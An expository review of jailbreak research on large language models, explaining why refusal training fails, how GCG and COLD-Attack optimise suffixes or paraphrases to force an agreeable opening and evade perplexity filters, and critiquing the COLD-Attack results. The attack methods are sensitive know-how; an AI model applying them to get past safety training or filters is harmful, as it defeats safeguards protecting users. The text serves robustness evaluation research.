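# Attribute-controlled adversarial attacks for evaluating the jailbreak robustness of large language models

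## Jailbreaks, suffix attacks and the properties an attack can vary in

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Users have found ways around these refusals since the first public chatbots appeared, by rewording requests, wrapping them in stories or attaching odd strings of characters. Researchers and developers now make jailbreaks to measure how well a model's refusals hold up.

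The results of a jailbreak robustness evaluation depend on which jailbreaks it uses. The same harmful request can be written as a blunt question, a cheerful question, a paragraph of bureaucratic language, or a question followed by gibberish, and a model that refuses one version may answer another. In an attribute-controlled attack, the tester deliberately changes a property of the prompt, such as its style or its position in a longer text, and records whether the model still refuses. All the versions start from the same plain request, called the seed request.

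### Refusal training and two ways it can fail

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and this pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge. They then train it to follow instructions by having people or another model compare candidate answers and making the preferred answers more probable. Refusal training applies the same method to harmful requests, with a refusal as the preferred answer, but the knowledge that would go into a harmful answer stays in the model.

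Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why this arrangement breaks, one of which they call competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing scores badly on the first two. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. The model writes this opening because training penalises it for ignoring harmless instructions, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. The attack worked on seven of 32 harmful requests against GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, and on two when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable opening. The numbers are small, but a companion attack, which forbids the usual wording of refusals, went from eight successes to none when Wei and colleagues inverted its rules.

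The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues tried 32 requests in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, and 29 of its replies were neither refusals nor answers, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone will solve neither problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

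If mismatched generalisation explains jailbreaks, an unfamiliar style could get a request through even when nothing in the prompt discourages refusal. Under competing objectives, style should matter mainly where it changes the model's instructions. Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly, because the companies kept the models' training private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) set out to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. But a combined prompt may also add competing demands, so its success does not show which cause is responsible.

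*Jailbroken* also reports that a popular role-play prompt succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests against GPT-4 and on none against Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model from the same spring. But Claude refused even a harmless control request in the same role-play prompt, so it had apparently learned to refuse the prompt's form regardless of the request.

### Suffix optimisation and GCG

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Automatic methods had worked well against image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, but words can't be changed in such small steps. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) overcame this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG is a suffix attack, which means it leaves the request unchanged and appends an automatically optimised string.

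The optimiser needs a number to push down. One could ask for a particular harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a string tuned to one of them would be useless for other requests. Zou and colleagues instead targeted the first few words of the reply. If the request were for a bread recipe, the target would be an opening that agrees to give a bread recipe. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the whole input, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target opening. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

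$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right),$$

which is the same as making the agreeable opening as probable as possible. The wager is that a model which has begun to answer will carry on, and this is competing objectives again, with a machine now looking for the pressure point.

At each step, the search uses the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would respond to small changes in the input, to shortlist promising replacements for each token of the suffix. It then computes the true loss for a random batch of single replacements from the shortlist and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues also optimised one suffix over many requests at once. A suffix tuned on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 other requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. AutoPrompt, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 35%.

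GCG's suffixes mostly read as gibberish because its objective contains no term for grammar or sense, as *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out. A token is kept if it raises the probability of the target opening, even if it doesn't fit the tokens around it. Zou and colleagues found that some suffixes contained fragments resembling an instruction to produce that opening, but many had less structure. They also suggested that nobody had built such an attack sooner because earlier work on text had tried to fool classifiers. An attack on a classifier must preserve the text's meaning, so fooling it with gibberish proves nothing. Gibberish is acceptable in an attack on a chatbot because the harmful request still appears, word for word, before the suffix.

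### Perplexity

The usual measure of gibberish is perplexity, which is low for text that a language model finds easy to predict and high for text it does not. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is computed by taking the negative logarithm of each token's probability given everything before it, averaging these values over the tokens, and exponentiating the result. A perplexity of 12 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

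Perplexity is easy to calculate by hand for a very small language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give word probabilities from a set of restaurant enquiries in Berkeley, using a model that looks back only one word. For "I want English food" they are 0.25 for "I" at the start of a sentence, 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", and 0.5 for "food" after "English". The product is about 0.000045. Inverting it and taking the fourth root, since there are four tokens, gives a perplexity of about 12.2. For "I want Chinese food" the last two probabilities become 0.0065 and 0.52, and the perplexity falls to about 7.7. Both sentences are good English, but the second has a lower perplexity because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often.

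Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to one particular model, and it is only loosely related to readability or meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo changes nothing for a human reader but multiplies the perplexity by more than seven, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it. Perplexity is still informative for GCG's output because the differences are so large. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set a threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in Zou and colleagues' benchmark. On five models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes fell below it.

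### Counting successes

The standard figure for an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts that a stated judging rule counts as successful. The judge that applies the rule may be a person, another language model or a simple search for refusal phrases. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a judge $J$ takes a response $R_i$ and the seed request $P_i$ and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so that over $n$ requests

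$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

The judge compares the response with the seed request rather than the disguised prompt, so if the model misinterprets the disguise and gives a helpful answer to a different question, that answer does not count as a jailbreak.

Studies judge success by different rules, which affects the attack success rate (ASR) they report. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not. Zou and colleagues required a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request. Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. Against GPT-3.5, a single suffix from Zou and colleagues had an ASR of 47.4%. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the ASR was 86.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success rate" misleading because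 the figure usually measures the share of goals an attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked.

An ASR also depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which GCG requires. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and see the model's output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker gets the model's scores for possible next tokens or only the finished text.

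Finally, attacks can be static or adaptive. A tester fixes a static attack before querying the target, and revises an adaptive one based on how the target model or its defences behave. The same string can be both at different times. A GCG suffix is adaptive while the optimiser works on an open model, and static once somebody pastes it into a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard for testing defences, which requires the attacker to redesign the attack around the defence, not just run an off-the-shelf optimiser against the defended model. Wei and colleagues used "adaptive" more loosely, for a tally that counts a request as broken if any of 28 attacks succeeded on it. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both failed on all 32 requests by that tally.

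### The attributes

An attribute is a property of the attack prompt that a tester can set or measure independently of the request. The attributes in this literature fall into four groups.

An attack's surface form can vary in style (formal or chatty, prose or verse), sentiment (emotional tone) and fluency (roughly measured by perplexity).

Coherence is how well text fits with the text around it, which is distinct from fluency. A well-formed sentence about ferns in the middle of a railway timetable is fluent but not coherent. Position is where the added or altered text stands: before the request, after it, or between it and a further instruction. GCG fixes position at the end and does not constrain the other properties. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes fluency, sentiment, coherence and position constraints that the attack must satisfy.

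Stealth, the remaining attribute, is how hard an attack is for a specified observer to recognise, since observers differ in what they detect. Google's 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini* covers a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email for an AI assistant to read. In that report, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text. A human reader might well do the opposite, ignoring a line of stray characters but noticing a plainly worded harmful request. Guo and colleagues warn that fluency alone does not guarantee stealth.

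Stealth matters when a filter or a moderator stands between the prompt and the reply, and it should then be judged by what that particular observer can detect. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible, because nobody checks a chatbot's inputs by eye. That holds for someone typing alone into an unfiltered model.

A harmless request shows how attributes can change while the meaning stays put. The seed request here is "How do I repot a fern?"

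| Attribute changed | Wording |
|---|---|
| Style | "Kindly advise on the correct procedure for repotting a fern." |
| Sentiment | "I'm dreading this, but how do I repot a fern?" |
| Position | "I have Saturday free for the garden. How do I repot a fern? After that I'll sweep the shed." |

The versions have the same meaning in practice, because the same answer would satisfy all of them and a judge could score every reply against the seed request. Strictly, the meaning shifts a little, since the second version reveals something about the speaker's mood. The attributes also don't vary independently. The formal version is longer than the original and will have a different perplexity, and the third adds context as well as changing the position. An experimenter who wants to show that style alone caused a change in ASR has to check what else changed.

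### Topic, search and packaging

Attacks also vary in topic and search procedure, which are easy to confuse with attributes. The topic of the harmful request belongs to the seed. Models refuse some topics more reliably than others, so an experiment that compares polite requests about fraud with rude requests about weapons cannot isolate the effect of politeness. The search procedure is how the tester arrived at the prompt. The target model receives the same tokens whether a person wrote a formal version of a request in a minute or an optimiser reached the identical sentence after thousands of steps.

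*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 30 published attacks along two axes that reflect this separation. The first is the search method. Some attacks construct a single prompt. Others draw many random variants and keep one that works, adjust their strategy between attempts without using the target's replies, or query the target repeatedly and refine the prompt based on its replies. The second axis, termed the carrier, is how the prompt packages the harmful intent: as a paraphrase, a story or role, a formal document such as code or an equation, an encoding that the model must undo, or a mixture of these.

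Attacks can also be classified by the access to the model they require, independently of both axes. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks mainly into white-box and black-box. This helps a tester work out who could mount an attack, but the tester can infer little from it about the finished text, since white-box methods have produced both GCG's gibberish and readable sentences.

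A carrier is closer to a single attribute, but it usually combines several. Turning a request into code changes its style, length, perplexity and the position of the sensitive words. If coded requests succeed more often than plain ones, any of these changes could be responsible. The search can also mislead, because a difference in ASR between a method that tries 50 variants and a single rewrite may come from the number of tries. An experiment on attributes therefore has to hold the seed requests and the search fixed, and preferably change less than a whole carrier.

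### One score for many attacks

Evaluations commonly boil a model's performance down to one number. Behind it lies an attack set, the collection of attacks the evaluation uses, with their settings and weights. If attack $a$ has weight $w_a$, and the weights add up to one, the model's overall failure rate is

$$S = \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{ASR}_a.$$

The weight given to each attack can decide which of two models looks safer. In *Jailbroken*, the role-play prompt had an ASR of 75% against GPT-4 and 0% against Claude v1.3, while an attack that disguises the sensitive words of a request had 34% against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude. Weighted equally, the two attacks give GPT-4 a failure rate of about 55% and Claude one of about 30%. If role-play makes up only a tenth of the attack set, GPT-4 scores 38% and Claude 53%, so the ranking reverses even though neither model has changed. The two models tie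 when role-play makes up a quarter of the set, but the exact crossover is uncertain because each ASR comes from only 32 requests. The two attacks also differ in much more than one attribute.

Newer models still have this problem. Fang and colleagues, whose attacks on GPT-5.1 had ASRs from 0% to 94%, warn that a single robustness score "can hide large pockets of vulnerability". If robustness differs by attribute, such a score can be read in three ways. It might estimate how often the model would fail against the prompts real attackers send, in which case the weights in the average should be based on evidence about those attackers. It might represent the worst a determined attacker could do, in which case an average is the wrong statistic. Or it might describe only the attacks in the test set. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how much changing one attribute alone affects the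 success rate.

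## Attack generation with explicit constraints: the COLD-Attack experiments

One way to vary an attribute deliberately is to build it into the search, so that the optimiser looks only for attack texts that have it. Guo and colleagues did this with COLD-Attack, which they presented in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the text the attacker is free to choose, and let $c_i(\mathbf{y})$ equal 1 if the text satisfies condition $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to

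$$\text{find } \mathbf{y} \text{ such that } c_i(\mathbf{y}) = 1 \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Condition $c_1$ requires the text to jailbreak the target model, and $c_2$ requires it to read fluently. The tester chooses the other conditions, which may fix the sentiment, the position or particular words.

Without $c_1$, this is controllable text generation, a standard problem in language processing with harmless uses, such as writing a fluent sentence that contains the words "fern" and "Saturday". Guo and colleagues could therefore take an existing method and add attack success as another requirement.

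### COLD decoding

COLD-Attack takes its method from *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), short for constrained decoding with Langevin dynamics. Language models generate text from left to right, so they have trouble with conditions that depend on what comes later. One of the paper's test tasks was to supply the missing middle sentence of a short story. In one story, the narrator buys red shoes and ends up with a white pair without heels. A model that saw only the opening continued with a remark about wearing the shoes to the beach, while COLD produced "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock."

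COLD replaces each yes-or-no condition with an energy, a number that gets lower as the text meets the condition better. The total energy is a weighted sum,

$$E(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_i \lambda_i E_i(\mathbf{y}), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

and it defines a probability for every possible text:

$$p(\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\exp\{-E(\mathbf{y})\}}{Z}.$$

Texts with lower energy are more probable. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but it is infeasible to compute because it sums over every text of the given length. Langevin dynamics can draw samples without $Z$ because it uses only the gradient of the energy.

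A slope makes sense only where small steps are possible, and there is no small step from "fern" to "cactus". COLD therefore works on a soft sequence, which holds a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The scores convert into probabilities, so a position can be 70% "fern" and 30% "cactus" while the search is running. Writing $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ for the scores, each step computes

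$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{(n+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E\big(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{(n)}\big) + \epsilon^{(n)}.$$

The gradient term moves the scores towards lower energy, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$. The last term is random noise, which starts large to help the search leave poor solutions and shrinks during the run. In theory, with suitable steps and noise, the process eventually samples from $p$. A real run stops after a fixed number of steps, so its samples only approximate $p$.

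COLD converts the soft sequence into text one token at a time, from left to right. At each position, it takes a language model's most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest score in the soft sequence. Picking the highest-scoring token without this filter often gives clumsy text, because the energies conflict. Fluency is therefore used both as an energy during the search and as a filter at the end.

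Qin and colleagues measured how much competition between energies reduces text quality. When they asked for sentences containing given words, COLD included 94.5% of the words, against 91% for NeuroLogic, a method designed for that task. But human raters gave COLD's sentences 2.07 out of 3 for fluency and NeuroLogic's 2.53. In the story task, removing the energy that makes the ending predictable from the middle sentence raised the grammar score from 4.17 to 4.61 out of 5, while overall coherence fell from 2.83 to 2.77. They gave no error bars, so the coherence difference may be noise, but grammar improved whichever constraint they removed.

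### The energies in COLD-Attack

Guo and colleagues use four kinds of energy. The energy for attack success is GCG's loss, which falls as an agreeable opening to the reply becomes more probable. The fluency energy compares the soft sequence with a language model's predictions. Let $q_i(v)$ be the probability that the soft sequence gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $p_i(v)$ the probability that the language model gives it after the preceding tokens. Then

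$$E_{\text{flu}} = -\sum_i \sum_v p_i(v) \log q_i(v).$$

This energy is low when the soft sequence favours the tokens that the language model expects. For similarity of meaning, the method averages the embeddings of the tokens in the attack text $\mathbf{y}$ and in the seed request $\mathbf{x}$ (an embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token) and measures the angle between the two averages:

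$$E_{\text{sim}}(\mathbf{y}) = -\cos\big(\operatorname{emb}(\mathbf{y}), \operatorname{emb}(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

The last energy, $E_{\text{lex}}$, falls as the text includes more of the required words. With its sign reversed, it keeps specified words out.

A harmless example shows how the weights determine the outcome. Suppose the task is to reword "How do I repot a fern?" so that it includes the word "happy". This is not an attack, so the success term is omitted. The energies below are invented.

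| Candidate | Fluency | Meaning | Required word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How should I repot my fern?" | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "I'd be happy to learn how to repot a fern." | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Happy how do I repot a fern?" | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If every weight is 1, the totals are 6, 4 and 6, and the sentence about being happy to learn is the most likely because it has the lowest total. If these were the only possible texts, COLD would draw it about 79% of the time. Cutting the weight on the required word to 0.25 changes the totals to 3, 4 and 6, so the plain question becomes the most likely even though it lacks the word. Restoring that weight to 1 and cutting the fluency weight to 0.1 gives 5.1, 2.2 and 1.5, which makes the garbled sentence the most likely.

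The original formulation required a text to meet every condition. A weighted sum lets a text make up for failing one condition by doing well on another, so the tester has to check afterwards whether the output has the intended attribute. This trade-off also affects attack success. When Guo and colleagues raised the fluency weight in attacks on Llama 2, the attack success rate fell, which they attribute to the search giving less emphasis to the success term.

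### Three settings, and what the energies can miss

Guo and colleagues combined these energies in three settings. In the continuation setting, the attack text follows an unchanged request, as a GCG suffix does, but the request and suffix must read fluently together. In the paraphrase setting, the attack text replaces the request and must keep its meaning, leaving no suffix for a defender to cut off. In the insertion setting, the attack text goes between the request and a further instruction about the form of the answer. In a harmless example, a sentence placed between "How do I repot a fern?" and "Write the answer as a postcard" would have to fit the text on both sides.

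Each energy is a proxy for the property the tester wants, and the two don't always match. Averaging embeddings ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" as identical in meaning. Keywords are an equally crude measure of sentiment. "I'm not happy about repotting this fern" is negative but contains a positive word, while "I can't wait to repot this fern" is cheerful without any obvious keyword. The success energy favors an agreeable opening, but a model can open agreeably and then go off topic, or comply without the expected opening.

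COLD-Attack has no separate energy term for coherence. Qin and colleagues used separate terms to fit a sentence to the text after it, including one based on a language model that reads from right to left, while Guo and colleagues relied on the fluency of the whole prompt. Guo and colleagues checked the continuation attacks with BERT, an older language model trained partly to predict whether one sentence follows another, and it accepted between 88% and 98% of the suffixes. However, BERT learned this task by distinguishing real next sentences from randomly chosen ones, so a suffix on the right topic could pass without following on properly.

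COLD-Attack has no energy function for stealth either. Guo and colleagues infer stealth from fluency and the attack text's position. A later survey, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), nevertheless lists stealth, along with fluency, emotion and context, as a requirement that COLD-Attack can meet.

### The comparison with other attacks

The main tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests released with GCG. The targets were four small open models from 2023: Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Llama 2, each with about seven billion parameters. Guo and colleagues scored every response in two ways. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and GPT-4 judged whether the response fulfilled the harmful request. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgements better than the keyword rule did.

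The experiments compared COLD-Attack with GCG, a version of GCG that penalizes high perplexity, and two unrelated methods both called AutoDAN, which researchers distinguish by first author. AutoDAN-Zhu builds a readable suffix one token at a time. AutoDAN-Liu starts from jailbreak prompts written by people and uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter the more successful ones.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the continuation setting, with the perplexity of the prompts used against Llama 2.

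| Attack | Llama 2, keywords | Llama 2, GPT-4 judge | Llama 2, perplexity | Mistral, keywords | Mistral, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 | 4 | – | 6 | 4 |
| GCG | 90 | 68 | 5,740 | 100 | 42 |
| GCG with perplexity penalty | 82 | 28 | 1,142 | 100 | 32 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 92 | 68 | 152 | 92 | 84 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 60 | 66 | 102 | – | – |
| COLD-Attack | 92 | 66 | 25 | 92 | 90 |

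On Llama 2, GCG and COLD-Attack succeed on nearly the same number of requests, differing by one out of 50 as judged by GPT-4, but GCG's perplexity is more than 200 times higher. An attack on this model could therefore be fluent without losing effectiveness. Simply adding a perplexity penalty to GCG cut its success rate from 68% to 28% and still left its perplexity above 1,000.

These results don't establish how much fluency itself helps or hurts an attack, because the methods also differ in other ways. COLD-Attack generated eight candidate prompts for each request, and GPT-4 then chose the one with the most harmful response. Guo and colleagues also gave AutoDAN-Zhu eight candidates, but GCG only one. If GPT-4 picked a successful candidate whenever there was one, COLD-Attack's 66% on Llama 2 is the share of requests for which at least one of the eight worked. The success rate of a single candidate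 could then be as low as 13%, if every request were equally easy, or as high as 66%, if each request either always worked or never did. GPT-4 also both selected the candidates and judged the results, so any quirk in how it rates harm would raise COLD-Attack's score at both stages.

GCG had a different problem on Mistral, where its search could stop at a refusal. The search ended as soon as a response contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list, and the list lacked some phrases that Mistral uses. Guo and colleagues give this as the reason for GCG's poor result, so the gap between 42% and 90% is partly due to a flaw in the stopping rule.

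The perplexity column also favours COLD-Attack by design, because the method's fluency energy and final filter both steer towards tokens with high probability under a language model, which is what perplexity measures. Guo and colleagues computed perplexity with Vicuna, which was also one of the targets. The low figure confirms that the optimisation worked, but people might still find the prompts odd.

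With only 50 requests, a rate of 66% has a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 78%. Guo and colleagues also ran COLD-Attack on all 520 AdvBench requests, where its success rate on Llama 2 was 67% as judged by GPT-4, so the small sample was not misleading in that case. They didn't report the other methods on the full set. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, COLD-Attack had a success rate of 52%, compared with 46% for AutoDAN-Liu and 36% for AutoDAN-Zhu.

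COLD-Attack was also faster than GCG, taking about 15 minutes per request on Llama 2 compared with almost four hours. Its prompts were much less similar to each other than AutoDAN-Zhu's, as measured by Self-BLEU, which ranges from 0 when the texts in a set share no wording to 1 when they overlap completely. AutoDAN-Zhu scored 1.00 on all four models, while COLD-Attack scored between 0.29 and 0.48. An evaluation that uses AutoDAN-Zhu may therefore repeatedly test close variants of one attack.

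The prompts transferred only partly to commercial models. Guo and colleagues sent prompts optimised on the open models, unchanged, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. COLD-Attack succeeded on 16% to 32% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 30% to 36% against GPT-4, depending on which open model the prompts came from. The plain requests succeeded 2% and 6% of the time, respectively. AutoDAN-Liu, which starts from human-written prompts, did better against GPT-3.5, at 40% to 60%.

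### Paraphrase and insertion

In the paraphrase setting, COLD-Attack succeeded on 74% of requests against Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reword the same requests, 4% succeeded, the same rate as for the plain requests. Both sets of rewordings stayed about equally close to the originals, scoring 0.71 and 0.75 on BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity between text embeddings. Rewording alone evidently did not raise the success rate against Llama 2. COLD-Attack's rewordings worked because the optimiser used the model's own gradients to find them, and because GPT-4 then picked the best of eight.

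Results for Mistral were similar, at 90% for COLD-Attack's paraphrases and 6% for GPT-4's. The high rates therefore reflect the effect of COLD-Attack's search, and they can't be used to estimate how often a model would comply with someone who merely rephrases a request.

For the insertion tests, Guo and colleagues wrote four kinds of instruction, each requiring the answer to do one of the following: have a given emotional tone, include certain words, follow a file format or imitate a social media post. The table shows success rates on Llama 2 as percentages, with the keyword score before the GPT-4 score.

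| Instruction about the answer | COLD-Attack | AutoDAN-Zhu | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 80 / 88 | 94 / 72 | 62 / 52 |
| Required words | 88 / 86 | 84 / 68 | 64 / 50 |
| Format | 80 / 86 | 84 / 74 | 44 / 44 |
| Style | 80 / 80 | 92 / 66 | 54 / 42 |

AutoDAN-Zhu ranks first in three of the four tests under keyword matching, but COLD-Attack ranks first in all four under GPT-4's scoring. In their tests on GPT-3.5, Guo and colleagues noticed that AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts often led to off-topic answers, which a keyword rule counts as successes because they contain no refusal. The same may have happened in these four tests. But GPT-4 was also used to select the responses it scored, and COLD-Attack's GPT-4 score is higher than its keyword score in two of the tests. A judge not used for selection could have shown how much of COLD-Attack's lead comes from better answers and how much from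 using GPT-4 for both selection and scoring.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the results show the importance of controlling position explicitly. But in the first version of their paper, they explain that the inserted text for AutoDAN-Zhu and GCG was reused suffixes. Those methods had optimised their suffixes for the end of a prompt, while COLD-Attack had optimised its text for the middle, so the comparison can't rank the algorithms. It does suggest that a suffix becomes less effective when it moves, at least for GCG, whose GPT-4 score drops from 68% at the end of a prompt to between 42% and 52% in the middle. The added instruction also changes the task, however, so position may not explain the whole drop.

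The inserted text also had to leave the final instruction intact. On Llama 2, responses to COLD-Attack's prompts followed that instruction in 64% to 72% of cases, compared with 44% to 52% for AutoDAN-Zhu's. The paper's text reports a rate above 68% for COLD-Attack on every model and instruction, but its table lists 64% for emotional tone on Llama 2.

### Sentiment

The sentiment experiment comes closest to changing one attribute and measuring the effect. Guo and colleagues generated paraphrases of the same 50 requests twice, once with positive keywords such as "joyful" and once with negative ones such as "anxious". The table shows the percentage of prompts that had the intended sentiment and the percentage that GPT-4 judged successful. The last column shows the success rate of paraphrases generated without a sentiment requirement.

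| Model | Positive: sentiment met | Positive: success | Negative: sentiment met | Negative: success | No requirement: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 | 64 | 100 | 64 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 70 | 56 | 96 | 80 | 78 |
| Mistral | 94 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | 96 | 58 | 76 | 40 | 74 |

Negative prompts worked better against Mistral and Guanaco, positive prompts worked better against Llama 2, and Vicuna showed no difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotion's effect on safety depends on the model. If so, testing with only positive prompts would make Mistral look much safer than testing with only negative prompts, and would make Llama 2 look much less safe.

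Fifty requests are enough to show an effect of sentiment for Mistral but not for Llama 2. Because both sentiments were tested on the same requests, the proper test depends on how many requests succeeded under only one sentiment. The paper reports only the total successes for each sentiment, which narrow the range of that number but don't determine it. For Mistral, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time for any number in that range. For Llama 2, the probability is between 0.4% and 25%, depending on the number. The Llama 2 difference may therefore be due to chance, and the claim that the two models lean in opposite directions depends on it.

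For Guanaco, the paper's text reports a gain of 14 percentage points from positive to negative sentiment, but its table shows 56% and 80%, a gain of 24. Both the first and final versions of the paper contain this mismatch. The difference matters because a gain of 24 points would arise by chance at most about 5% of the time, while a gain of 14 points could arise by chance up to 30% of the time.

The prompts also met the sentiment requirement unevenly. For Guanaco, only 35 of the 50 prompts meant to be positive were positive, while 48 of the 50 meant to be negative were negative. Guo and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the success rates cover only prompts with the target sentiment. The rates don't fit this description, because no whole number of successes out of 35 gives 56%. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if the denominator were always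 50.

Guo and colleagues may have counted only prompts with the right sentiment as successes but still divided by 50. In that case, Guanaco's positive prompts would have succeeded 28 times out of 35 (80%) and its negative prompts 40 times out of 48 (83%). Guanaco's gap would almost disappear, because it would have come from the optimiser's trouble in writing positive prompts for that model. Llama 2's gap would shrink from 18 points to about 8, while Mistral's would still be 26. If the successes instead include prompts that missed the sentiment, the true rate for Guanaco's positive prompts could be as low as 37%, and the gap would be larger than reported.

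The last column of the table raises a further doubt. Mistral failed on 90% of the requests whether the paraphrases had no sentiment requirement or had to be negative. Negative wording therefore didn't make Mistral more vulnerable, and the 30-point gap comes entirely from the lower success rate of the positive prompts. Across the four models, adding a sentiment requirement lowered the success rate in six of eight cases, and the only increase was two points.

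This could mean that cheerful wording makes Mistral more cautious. It could also mean that positive keywords are harder to work into a harmful request, so the optimiser couldn't lower the success energy as far. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the optimiser wrote a new prompt for each sentiment, which changed many other features of the text. A cleaner design would change only the emotional wording of finished prompts.

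In the insertion setting, Guo and colleagues also asked Llama 2 for answers in an excited or a sad tone. The keyword success rate was 80% for the excited tone and 64% for the sad one. The difference is in the same direction as in the earlier Llama 2 result, but here the sentiment is that of the requested answer, not the attack. With 50 requests, the 16-point gap could again be due to chance.

### The missing system prompt

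Guo and colleagues followed earlier work in running all these experiments without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. After ICML accepted the paper, people trying to reproduce the results raised the issue on GitHub, where the code is hosted. Guo and colleagues responded by adding an appendix with tests of three of the models using their default system prompts.

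As judged by GPT-4, COLD-Attack's success rate fell from 66% to 38% on Llama 2 and from 90% to 64% on Mistral, but rose from 86% to 88% on Vicuna. The default prompts may explain the difference. Vicuna's instructs the model to give helpful, detailed and polite answers and doesn't mention safety, while the other two instruct the model to avoid harm or to be safe. The drop on Mistral does not show up under the keyword rule, by which the success rate rose from 92% to 98%.

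The system prompt, a few sentences of instructions, also lowered the other methods' success rates. AutoDAN-Zhu dropped from 68% to 18% on Llama 2 and from 84% to 20% on Mistral, and AutoDAN-Liu from 66% to 32% on Llama 2. The prompt also changed the apparent differences between attacks. On Llama 2, these two and COLD-Attack were within two points of each other without it, but COLD-Attack was six points ahead of AutoDAN-Liu and 20 ahead of AutoDAN-Zhu with it.

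Guo and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints caused COLD-Attack's decline. GCG has only one loss to reduce, and it reached a very small value even with a system prompt. COLD-Attack has to balance several energies, and its success energy stayed much higher even without a system prompt. At that level, many attacks still worked without a system prompt, but fewer worked with one. Also, a low success energy for the soft sequence, which blends tokens, doesn't guarantee a low one for the tokens the decoder picks.

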